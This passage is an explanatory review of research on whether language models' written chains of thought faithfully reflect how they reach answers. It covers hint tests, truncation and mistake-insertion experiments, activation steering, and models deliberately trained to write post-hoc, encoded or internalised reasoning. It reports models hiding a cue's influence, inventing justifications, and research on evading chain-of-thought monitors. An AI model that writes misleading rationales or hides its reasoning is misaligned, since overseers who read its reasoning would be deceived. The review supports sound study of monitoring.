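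The lowest rates are also uncertain. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs, or roughly 97, are still ambiguous despite their filtering, which is more than the 18 or so pairs on which DeepSeek-R1 was unfaithful. Ambiguity mattered in earlier versions of the study, where the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. But ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of over 13%.

More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its reasoning limit increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the smaller limit, it often replied that it lacked the information to answer, whereas with the larger one it continued reasoning and sometimes made up a justification for answering yes or no.

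The researchers interpret the pattern as post-hoc rationalisation, but they acknowledge that the order of the two names might instead affect which facts the model recalls. The rationale could then accurately report the facts that led to the answer. In about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, so faulty recall may explain many of these. In about 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, as Gemini did with the river, and recall can't explain those.

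The study also examines 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem is to find every whole number n for which the equation 2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one combination for n = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and correctly answered that only n = 1 works. The chain of thought contains no such examination, so the answer must have come from something else, perhaps a guess from the failed attempt. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a new conversation, it identified the deduction as invalid.

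Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models with reasoning training all took fewer of these shortcuts than their counterparts without it. Memorised solutions don't seem to be the only cause, because the shortcuts also appeared in solutions to problems from an exam held after the models were trained.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete rationales as unfaithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they point out that any explanation leaves out part of the computation. In the chemistry example, the model might really have worked through the steps it wrote down, and the professor's remark might only have made it more likely to choose some of them. The rationale would then describe the steps accurately but omit the remark's influence.

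One study tested three small models with hints that took the form of a professor's opinion, an answer in attached data, or black squares. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the rationales were unfaithful when the models switched their answers. The researchers then sampled many replies to each question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 replies from Google's gemma-3-4b mentioned it was nearly 90%. They take this as evidence that many rationales were merely incomplete, since the model could report the hint's influence.

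But the probability of at least one mention rises with k even if mentions are random. A model that mentioned the professor in 13% of its replies would mention him at least once in 16 replies about 89% of the time (1 - 0.87^16). This doesn't make the other 87% of replies more informative, and a user normally sees only one reply. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were random, the probability would have risen for every hint, but it barely rose for the attached data and the squares. Random mentions could also produce this result if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

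Their stronger argument is that a rationale can pass on the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They took a chain of thought written with the hint in the prompt and attached it to the question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more probable, so the written reasoning itself contributed to the effect. However, their automatic judge detected only 31% of mentions, so some of the chains it classified as not mentioning the hint may have done so.

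Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the chains themselves. They found 40 MMLU questions on which a hint, in the form of a professor's opinion, made a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at least 10 points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, gave the model the question and the first part of that chain, and let it continue. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible.

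In "nudged reasoning", a hint gradually influences the many small decisions in a chain of thought, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates whether an answer depends on the chain of thought from whether the chain of thought includes the important information from the prompt. An answer can depend on written steps that omit a cue, so the omission doesn't prove that the steps were irrelevant. But in Macar and colleagues' examples, each step looks like independent support for the answer even though the professor's opinion influenced which steps the model took. A rationale that omits this influence is at best partly faithful.

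### Cues that take work to follow

Another objection is that the usual cues are too easy for a model to use. It can copy an answer from attached data without reasoning in writing, so it doesn't need to mention the source. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model would have to reveal a cue that it could use only by reasoning in writing.

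Dhoot and colleagues describe and repeat an experiment by Emmons and colleagues. A simple cue states a wrong answer, while a complex cue gives a rule for calculating it, such as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, counting A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and gives option C. Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed the simple cue without mentioning it, but rarely followed the complex one and usually wrote out the calculation when they did.

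Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, each on 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer without a cue. They subtracted the share of replies that chose the cued option anyway from the share that silently followed the cue. For the simple cue, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For the complex cue, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. The largest difference for a complex cue was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex cue. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the complex cue fairly often but nearly always showed the calculation.

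This suggests that silent influence is mostly a problem with cues that are easy to use. However, the comparison somewhat favours the complex cue, because the judge applied a looser standard to it. With the simple cue, the model had to refer to the supplied answer or rely on it openly, whereas with the complex cue it only had to write out the calculation. Doing so shows that the model noticed the cue, but not necessarily that the cue decided its answer. Dhoot and colleagues also point out that a model may ignore a complex cue because following it takes effort.

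Models usually wrote out the steps for using a complex cue even when they could have used it silently, so inability doesn't fully explain their openness either. Dhoot and colleagues tested five kinds of complex cue, measuring how well each model could work out the answer with and without a chain of thought. Opus 4.8 could multiply numbers of several digits almost as well without one, while most of the other models could not. Silent following never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and cue. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing out the steps a habit, which different training could remove.

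### Omissions on hard questions

The complex cue requires its own calculation, but many real influences don't, even when the question is hard. Bürger and colleagues tested this with medical diagnosis. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B received a patient's record with up to 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory values, and had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They measured an attribute's influence by removing it from the record and checking how much less often the model made the right diagnosis, sampling up to 2,000 chains of thought per version of the record.

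They then selected the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the written reasoning can't just justify an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in these cases, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either as a reason, so the score M was close to zero for both. On a second set of cases, with 48 possible diseases, the model also often failed to mention the influence of age and sex.

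The models often copy the whole record before reasoning, so Bürger and colleagues counted an attribute only if the model used it in its argument. They checked the automatic judge against their own labels and found 93% to 95% agreement.

Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry must have come through the written reasoning, which mentioned neither. The researchers tested whether the model instead needs the chain of thought to interpret the laboratory values and adds the attribute's effect at the end. They took chains of thought written without the attribute and inserted the attribute into the record just before the model answered. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The professor's opinion had a similarly gradual effect in Macar and colleagues' experiment.

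The results are compatible with those for complex cues if the reliability of a chain of thought depends on how much written work the influence itself needs. A model has to calculate (X + D) mod 4 in several consecutive steps, but a patient's sex can slightly affect many steps that are mainly about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become reliable when using an influence takes enough consecutive steps, though they did not test this. Using a stereotype about a job applicant would probably take very few consecutive steps.

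Their evidence comes from four models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. A patient's sex is a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis, and a doctor might also leave it out of an explanation. In some cases it may have made a difference only because the decision was close, and it is debatable whether a good rationale has to mention that. A high score would not prove much either, because a model could get one by naming every attribute as a reason.

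## Testing whether the answer depends on the rationale

In a hint test, researchers change the question and read the rationale. They can also change the rationale itself and check whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after they delete or falsify its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on the written steps.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the rationales of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model in four ways. Its answers to algebra problems often depended on the rationale, but its answers to easy science questions hardly ever did. Larger models also tended to depend less on their rationales than a medium-sized model did. Whether the rationales were faithful is less clear, because a model that can answer without a rationale may still write a faithful one.

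The questions were multiple-choice and came from eight datasets. For each question, Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 rationales, which averaged four sentences.

### Cutting the rationale short

To find out how early the answer was settled, Lanham and colleagues cut each rationale off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. They also asked for an answer with no rationale. They then recorded how often these answers matched the one that followed the complete rationale. If the answer depends on the rationale, it should often change when most of the rationale is missing.

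Here is an invented example with four-sentence rationales for two kinds of question:

| Sentences kept | Algebra, same answer (%) | Science, same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 94 |
| 1 | 40 | 96 |
| 2 | 60 | 98 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |

Each column can be plotted as a curve against the share of the rationale kept. Lanham and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area between it and the 100% line. If straight lines join the points, the algebra curve averages 40%, 50%, 75% and 95% over its four stretches, or 65% overall, so the area above it is 0.35. For the science questions, the area is only 0.02. An area of 0 means that cutting the rationale never changed the answer. An area of 1 is practically impossible, since a model without a rationale will sometimes pick the same option by chance.

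In the algebra column, most of the change happens when the model gets the second and third sentences, so these seem to matter most. A jump at the last sentence would mean less, because that sentence usually states the answer and the model only has to copy it.

The real scores and those from the test with inserted mistakes are below. LogiQA has logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam. HellaSwag has questions about how a text continues, TruthfulQA about common misconceptions, and OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets about school science.

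| Dataset | Accuracy without rationale (%) | Accuracy with rationale (%) | Score, cut short | Score, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
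| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets.

A rationale can change many answers without making them better on average. LogiQA has the second-highest score, although rationales raised accuracy there by only one point. They must have corrected only slightly more answers than they made wrong.

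A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, a rationale can be faithful even when the model has already settled on its answer. If a model took both the museum's closing day and Ada's Monday visit into account before writing the rationale, deleting the rationale would not change the answer. The test shows what the model answers without the rationale, which may not show how it reached its answer when the rationale was present.

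### Inserting a mistake

In the next experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence of the rationale to introduce a mistake. The original model then continued the rationale from that point and gave an answer. If its answer depended on the rationale, the mistake should often change the answer.

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. In the altered rationale, the second figure was 20%. The model continued from this false figure, calculating that 20% of 30% is 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

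This example also shows a problem with multiple-choice questions. Lanham and colleagues cite it to show that models often pick the closest option when their result isn't listed. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would have missed the effect of the mistake.

All eight datasets scored higher on this test than when the rationale was cut short, and they ranked in almost the same order. Part of the increase may be random variation, because the model writes the rest of the rationale afresh after the inserted mistake, which could change its answer even if the altered sentence were true. The scores might also be too low. At least 80% of the insertions were plausible mistakes, so up to a fifth may have tested very little. A model may also correct a mistake, in which case its answer stays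 the same even though it used the rationale.

Anthropic had trained this model to be a helpful assistant. Lanham and colleagues suspect that models without such training would be more likely to follow an inserted mistake, because they have learned only to continue text plausibly. The results may therefore underestimate how much models such as the original GPT-3 depended on their rationales.

### Rewording the rationale or replacing it with dots

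The other two changes test for reasoning that a reader can't see in the text. For example, a model might encode useful information in its choice of words or punctuation. To test this, another model reworded the beginning of each rationale, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy should fall if the answers depended on hidden signals, but stay about the same if they depended only on the rationale's ordinary meaning or not on the rationale at all.

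The rewording model never saw the question, so it could not add a better argument. Lanham and colleagues avoided rewording whole rationales, since these nearly always end by stating the answer. On almost all of the datasets, rewording hardly changed accuracy, so signals hidden in the wording are unlikely to explain why rationales help.

Lanham and colleagues replaced the rationale with dots, repeating Wei and colleagues' test of whether extra computation alone explains the benefit. Wei and colleagues used a row of dots much shorter than a rationale, but Lanham and colleagues tried lengths from zero up to that of the longest rationale sampled for the question. Accuracy didn't increase at any length, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. This addresses the short length used in the earlier experiment, at least for models that haven't been trained to use dots.

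Other researchers have turned this test into a score for individual answers. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole rationale with a single "..." and counted the original rationale as faithful if the answer changed. Their questions contained hints, which stayed in the prompt after the replacement. The model could still follow the hint without a rationale, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the original rationale had no influence.

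### Dependence and accuracy

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a rationale. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness. Their models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on six of the eight datasets, and more often than the largest model on seven. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from rationales, so they may have been too weak to use them.

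Addition problems gave a similar result. Larger models changed their answers less often than smaller ones, and a given model did so less often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues therefore suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of public models, including Llama 2 and the much smaller Pythia models. They found that a model's bias towards one answer letter can distort the measure. On AQuA, the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same letter with and without a rationale 99.6% of the time, so by the original measure its rationales were almost entirely unfaithful. But it got only 24.8% of the questions right either way, so it was probably choosing the same letter nearly every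 time. The same model scored 100% on TruthfulQA without a rationale, because the right answer in that dataset was always (A). With the options shuffled, it scored 26%.

The habit of favouring one letter can also make a model look better. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters was guessing on AQuA too, but it gave the same letter with and without a rationale only 6.7% of the time. It presumably favoured a different letter in each case. The measure makes its rationales look highly faithful, although they did not improve its accuracy.

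Bentham and colleagues correct for this by dividing one share by another:

U = share of questions with the same letter with and without a rationale

N = share of questions with the same letter before and after shuffling the options, both without a rationale

Normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

If a model always chooses (A), U and N are both 1, and so is the normalised score. Suppose a capable model gives the same answer with and without a rationale on 90% of questions, so U is 0.90. When the options are shuffled, it follows the answer to its new position and gives the same letter only 25% of the time, so N is 0.25 and the normalised score is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. The score is therefore a ratio, not a percentage, and it is higher for the capable model.

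A linear relationship between unfaithfulness and accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variation before the correction and 74% after it, with more accurate models then scoring as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a model's rationales automatically become less faithful as its accuracy improves, and they advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. They suggest that a capable model may have learned the information in the written steps and can use it without writing the steps down.

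Much of the relationship follows from arithmetic. If a model gets 96% of questions right both with and without a rationale, as on ARC Easy, the two sets of answers must agree on at least 92% of the questions. The rationale can't change many answers, however faithful it is. The normalisation strengthens this link, because a model that can identify the right answer still picks it when its letter changes, which lowers N and raises the score. So the measure doesn't distinguish a model that ignores its rationale from one that can answer correctly without it.

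From the 7-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the share of unchanged answers rose on five of the eight datasets, for instance from 76% to 92% on ARC Easy. It fell from 46% to 39% on AQuA and from 59% to 57% on MMLU. The largest model also benefited most from rationales on these two datasets, gaining over nine points on each. The declines are small, but they suggest that a model's reliance on the rationale depends more on whether it needs help with the task than on its size.

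*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) runs the four tests in different languages and reports that faithfulness is higher in languages with less available text. A model that knows a language less well may rely more on its written steps. However, the estimates differ in direction across the tests.

### Reading the answer before the rationale

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it writes anything. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

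The tests used five models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, and prompts with four worked examples. Each question had two possible answers. Depending on the task, the model had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed logically, whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, or whether a statement about sports was plausible.

For 500 training questions, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations that came before a final "yes" and those that came before a final "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

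w = (average activations before "yes") - (average activations before "no")

They then measured how closely the activations for new questions pointed in this direction. The AUC is the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the five models, calculated from the published results:

| Task | Change in accuracy from rationales (points) | AUC before the rationale |
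|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | -0.2 | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 | 0.996 |
| Sports | +9.4 | 0.910 |
| Logic | +9.7 | 0.748 |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where rationales helped least, with one notable exception. Rationales raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on logic questions by 24 points, yet its answers were the most predictable of any model's on that task (AUC 0.878). So a fairly predictable answer may still depend on the rationale.

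Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When Cox and colleagues replaced the rationale with "...", at most 20% of answers changed for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading rationale, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. These models could usually answer without a rationale, but a false one could still mislead them, so deleting the rationale is not enough to test whether a model will follow it.

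Cox and colleagues then tested whether the direction w influences the answer, or only helps to predict it. While the model wrote its rationale and answer, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every token, a technique called *steering*. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence linking the footballer Lionel Messi to basketball was plausible. It normally gave a true reason and said no. When they steered it towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to yes.

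Large changes to the activations can also disrupt a model, so as a control, Cox and colleagues added random changes of the same size at right angles to w. These changed up to about half of the answers, as random guessing would on yes-or-no questions. Steering along w was more effective in every case, especially in the larger models.

Some steered rationales supported the new answer with a false claim, as the one about Messi did. Others made only true claims, but the answer did not follow from them. Ye and Durrett found the same two failures in 2022. The experiment shows that steering a model towards an answer can produce both failures, which makes post-hoc rationalisation a more plausible explanation for the earlier cases.

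This result does not prove that the model's answer was fixed beforehand. Cox and colleagues found that w seems to represent general ideas, such as "impossible", instead of a specific answer. If a model detects an impossible detail early and then mentions it in the rationale, the rationale is faithful. They also kept adding w until the model had given its answer, so some of the effect may have come from w changing the final word directly. In a brief test on one reasoning model, they had some success in predicting the answer but little in changing it.

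### Models with known faults

Researchers can't usually check these tests against the truth, because nobody knows how a model really reached its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, got around this by building models with known faults. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways:

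- **Post-hoc reasoning.** The prompt gave the right answer, and the model learned to write a normal rationale for it.
- **Encoded reasoning.** The model learned to write its steps in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words.
- **Internalised reasoning.** The model learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task and then give the right answer to the question.

Liu and colleagues devised a score to detect each fault. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its answer after its own rationale, and q the probability it gives to the same answer when the prompt forbids a rationale. Then:

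Necessity = (log p - log q) / -(log p + log q)

The score is close to 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without the rationale, and 0 if removing it makes no difference. A second score uses the same formula but measures q with an irrelevant rationale of the same length. A third compares the original rationale with a reworded one.

The formula for the necessity score can make a trivial change look as important as a large one when the model is very confident. The score is 0.33 if removing the rationale lowers the probability from 50% to 25%, and about the same if the drop is from 99% to 98%.

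Each score detected the fault it was designed to detect. Removing the rationale revealed post-hoc reasoning, rewording it revealed encoded reasoning, and replacing it with irrelevant text revealed internalised reasoning. However, the signal from rewording was strongest early in training and then weakened. Liu and colleagues also struggled to keep the models accurate while teaching them to encode or internalise their reasoning.

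The post-hoc case was easy to detect. When Liu and colleagues removed the rationale, the prompt still contained the right answer, so the model only had to copy it. They had also chosen problems that another model solved less than 20% of the time without a rationale and more than 90% of the time with one, which made the fault easier to see. The results confirm that the scores can detect these faults on hard problems. But an ordinary model would also have a low necessity score on easy questions like those in ARC Easy, so a low score there would not show that anything was wrong.

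### Matching concepts and causal effect

A rationale might also be faithful if it involves the same ideas the model uses when it answers directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They treated each feature as a concept.

Wang and colleagues had each of five models answer once directly and once after a rationale. They compared the features active in the two runs at the point where the model gave its answer. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3, for instance, would be an effect of 0.5.

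The two runs generally shared many features, but the amount of overlap barely predicted how much those features affected the answer. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect on the answer, when 50% would be expected by chance. So a close match between the concepts in the two runs is weak evidence that those concepts determined the answer.

As a control, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of features that the two runs did not share. This had almost no effect, even when they matched the overall size of the change, so the shared features do seem to support the answer. But the experiment never changes the written rationale, so it can't show that the model needed to write the steps. Wang and colleagues also found that some of the most important shared concepts did not appear in the written rationale.

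### Larger models and faithfulness

Some recent results seem to contradict the finding that larger models are less faithful. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for the smallest edit to the input that would change its own answer, rather than for a reason.

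For example, a model might label a film review negative because it contains the sentence "The acting was terrible". If the researchers ask the model to edit the review so that the label would be positive, it could replace "terrible" with "wonderful". The researchers then give it the edited review to label. If the label changes, they count the explanation as faithful.

Larger models succeeded much more often on both film reviews and e-SNLI. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as evidence for the right label.

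This is compatible with the results of Lanham and colleagues, because greater ability lowers the score on their measure and raises it on the measure of Kalyvas and colleagues. A large model will probably call the review negative with or without a rationale, so by the first measure its answer doesn't depend on the rationale. It will probably also choose the right word to change, so it does well on the second. A small model might give a different answer after writing a rationale and then make an edit that fails to change the label.

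| What researchers change | Result they count as faithful | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| They remove the rationale | The answer changes | Usually less faithful above 13 billion parameters |
| The model edits the input | The answer changes | More faithful |
| They remove features common to the direct and reasoned answers | The answer becomes less likely | More faithful within a model family |

The last row shows the test by Wang and colleagues, who used only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a rationale. Lanham and colleagues count such cases as evidence against faithfulness.

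None of these results shows whether larger models write more faithful rationales. A model that answers correctly without its rationale may have used the same reasons internally. A successful edit is also weak evidence that a model can identify what determined its label, because replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" would change almost any competent model's label. In Young's hint tests, parameter count explained little of the difference between models. Whether a model can answer that kind of question without a rationale is probably a better guide to whether the rationale mattered than the model's size.

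Asking a model for its reasons first did not reliably make its edits more faithful. In one version of their experiment, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model identify the main reasons for its label before it edited the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they changed the model's own label less often, which made them a worse guide to what the model would do.

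## Methods that tie the answer to the rationale

A model that can answer a question without its rationale may give the same answer whatever the rationale contains. Researchers have tried to prevent this by dividing the work between two models, by training on altered rationales, and by leaving the last step to ordinary software. More recently, they have trained reasoning models to disclose what influenced them. Most of these methods make answers depend more on rationales, though sometimes only slightly, and none ensures that the rationale is true.

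### PINTO and its two losses

In PINTO (Wang et al., 2022), a large frozen model, GPT-NeoX, writes the rationales, and a small model, T5-Base, reads them and chooses the answer.

GPT-NeoX writes a separate rationale for every answer option. Each prompt contains seven worked examples, the new question with its options, and a statement that a particular option is the answer, which GPT-NeoX continues with a reason. The prompts make this statement about every option, so they don't indicate which one is right. For a question about where to put leftover cake, GPT-NeoX wrote that a refrigerator stores food and that an oven bakes cakes. Both statements are true, but only the first is a reason to choose its option.

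Wang and colleagues chose this design because a single rationale usually gives away an answer, which would leave the small model with nothing to decide. They assume that it is hard for GPT-NeoX to generate correct knowledge that supports a wrong option.

T5-Base then scores the options. Let q be the question, A the list of options, ai one of the options and ri its rationale. The score ρi is the average log-probability that T5-Base gives to the tokens of ai after reading q, A and ri. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, where R stands for all the rationales together:

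P(ai | q, A, R) = exp(ρi) / Σj exp(ρj)

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the usual one for multiple-choice questions:

L_std = -Σi Q(ai) log P(ai | q, A, R)

Q is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so this loss is low when T5-Base gives the right option a high probability. It doesn't prevent T5-Base from ignoring the rationales and relying on patterns that link certain questions to certain answers. The second loss therefore uses damaged rationales, R'. For each batch of training questions, the program either masks the rationales, so that T5-Base can't read them, or replaces 30% of their tokens with random ones. It also softens the target, which is called *label smoothing*:

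Q'(ai) = (1 - ε) Q(ai) + ε U(ai)

L_c-reg = -Σi Q'(ai) log P(ai | q, A, R')

U usually gives every option the same probability, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much confidence to remove. With five options and an ε of 0.5, for example, the target for the right option falls from 1 to 0.6, and the target for each wrong option rises from 0 to 0.1.

The second loss trains T5-Base to be less confident without a proper rationale, but not to change its answer. Even at 0.6, the right option has by far the highest target, so a model that met both targets perfectly would choose the right answer with or without a proper rationale.

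### How much PINTO's answers depend on the rationales

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with LAS, which scores how much a rationale helps a second model guess the first model's answer. These are some of their results:

| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA LAS | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | OpenBookQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 73.50 | 1.38 | – | – |
| GPT-NeoX, prompted | 38.41 | 11.66 | 33.80 | 14.67 |
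| T5-Base, no rationales | 58.68 | – | 55.85 | – |
| Two models, first loss only | 59.48 | 18.75 | 56.65 | 17.03 |
| Two models, question sometimes hidden in training | 59.64 | 20.40 | 57.55 | 18.76 |
| PINTO | 61.67 | 24.22 | 58.85 | 18.02 |

PINTO had the highest LAS on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and QASC. On OpenBookQA, training with the question sometimes hidden gave a slightly higher LAS. Both kinds of damage seem to matter, because masking alone gave an LAS of 17.44 on CommonsenseQA, lower than the first loss alone.

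The large gap between PINTO's 24.22 and GPT-3's 1.38 is hard to interpret. GPT-3's answers were right more often, so they may have been easier to guess from the question alone, which would leave its rationales less room to help.

PINTO's advantage over the other two-model systems also depends on which small model receives the rationales. When Wang and colleagues replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, PINTO's LAS on CommonsenseQA was 29.36, below the 29.50 from training with only the first loss and the 30.13 from hiding the question.

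In a more revealing stress test, they had GPT-NeoX write rationales for a different, randomly chosen question with the original answer options, and gave these to the small model. The small model presumably still saw the original question, since its accuracy would otherwise have collapsed. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 when the small model was trained with only the first loss.

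Wang and colleagues take the larger drops as evidence that PINTO is more faithful, and compared with the other systems, it is. But it still got about 59% of the CommonsenseQA questions right when given rationales for other questions, which is about what T5-Base achieves with no rationales. More answers may have changed than these totals show, since some changes could have corrected mistakes. Still, most of PINTO's accuracy clearly doesn't come from the rationales, as one would expect from a loss that only lowers confidence.

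A rationale can be false even when the answer depends on it. One StrategyQA question asks whether every astronaut has survived their space journey. The rationale GPT-NeoX generated for "no" was that Yuri Gagarin was the first astronaut to die and that he died in a plane crash. Gagarin was not the first, since Vladimir Komarov died the year before when his spacecraft crashed. Gagarin did die in a plane crash, but that is irrelevant because it was not a space journey. The rationale for "yes" described the deaths in the Challenger disaster, which are a good reason to answer "no". PINTO correctly answered "no", so its answer was paired with the flawed rationale about Gagarin.

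### SCOTT and contrastive decoding

In *SCOTT*, Wang and colleagues trained a single 3-billion-parameter student model to write a rationale and then an answer. The teacher model, GPT-NeoX, wrote the training rationales. Its prompt included the right answer to each question, but with greedy decoding it often wrote rationales that didn't support that answer.

*Contrastive decoding* is meant to correct this by favouring tokens that the answer makes more likely. Let p be the worked examples, q the question, a* the right answer and a' either a wrong answer or nothing. For each possible next token t, the program calculates how much more probable t is with a* in the prompt than with a':

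G(t) = log [P(t | p, q, a*, earlier tokens) / P(t | p, q, a', earlier tokens)]

It then adds the token with the highest value of

log P(t | p, q, a*, earlier tokens) + G(t)

Suppose the word "fruit" has a probability of 0.3 whether the prompt gives the answer as "no" or "yes", while "spine" has a probability of 0.2 with "no" and 0.05 with "yes". Greedy decoding picks "fruit". Contrastive decoding gives "fruit" a score of log 0.3 and "spine" a score of log 0.2 + log 4 = log 0.8, so it picks "spine".

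One question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With greedy decoding, GPT-NeoX's rationale was that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. With contrastive decoding against the wrong answer, its rationale was that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain couldn't pick strawberries. The second rationale overstates the case but, unlike the first, gives a reason for the answer.

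Annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales from each method:

| Decoding | Adds information (%) | Supports the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 65 | 48 |
| Contrast with no answer | 77 | 58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 82 | 63 |

This is an improvement, but more than a third of the best rationales still didn't support the answer. The annotators didn't rate whether the rationales were true. One question was whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension. According to the contrastive rationale, people should have at most 2,400 mg of sodium a day, and a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. The second figure is far too low, and if it were right, it would suggest that the pickles were fairly harmless. The annotators still rated this rationale above the greedy one, which was about calories.

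### Teaching a model to follow a rationale to the wrong answer

Better rationales don't guarantee that the student will use them. Wang and colleagues therefore also had the teacher write a rationale r' for a wrong answer a', and trained the student to give a' after reading r'. If the student reads that back pain is no obstacle to picking strawberries, it should answer "yes". The additional loss covers only the tokens of the answer:

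L_counterfactual = -Σi log P(ti | q, r', earlier answer tokens)

Under PINTO's second loss, the correct option remains the best choice even when the rationale is useless. The student's counterfactual loss requires a different answer to the same question, so the student can't satisfy it from the question alone. However, a keyword in the input marks each example as factual or counterfactual, so the student could in principle learn to follow the rationale only when the example is marked counterfactual.

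To test whether the student used its rationales, Wang and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in them with random ones. A student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so its answers mostly did not depend on its rationales. Students trained on contrastive rationales lost more accuracy, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. With intact rationales, all the students were about equally accurate. Larger students were more accurate but scored lower on faithfulness, much as Lanham and colleagues found with larger models.

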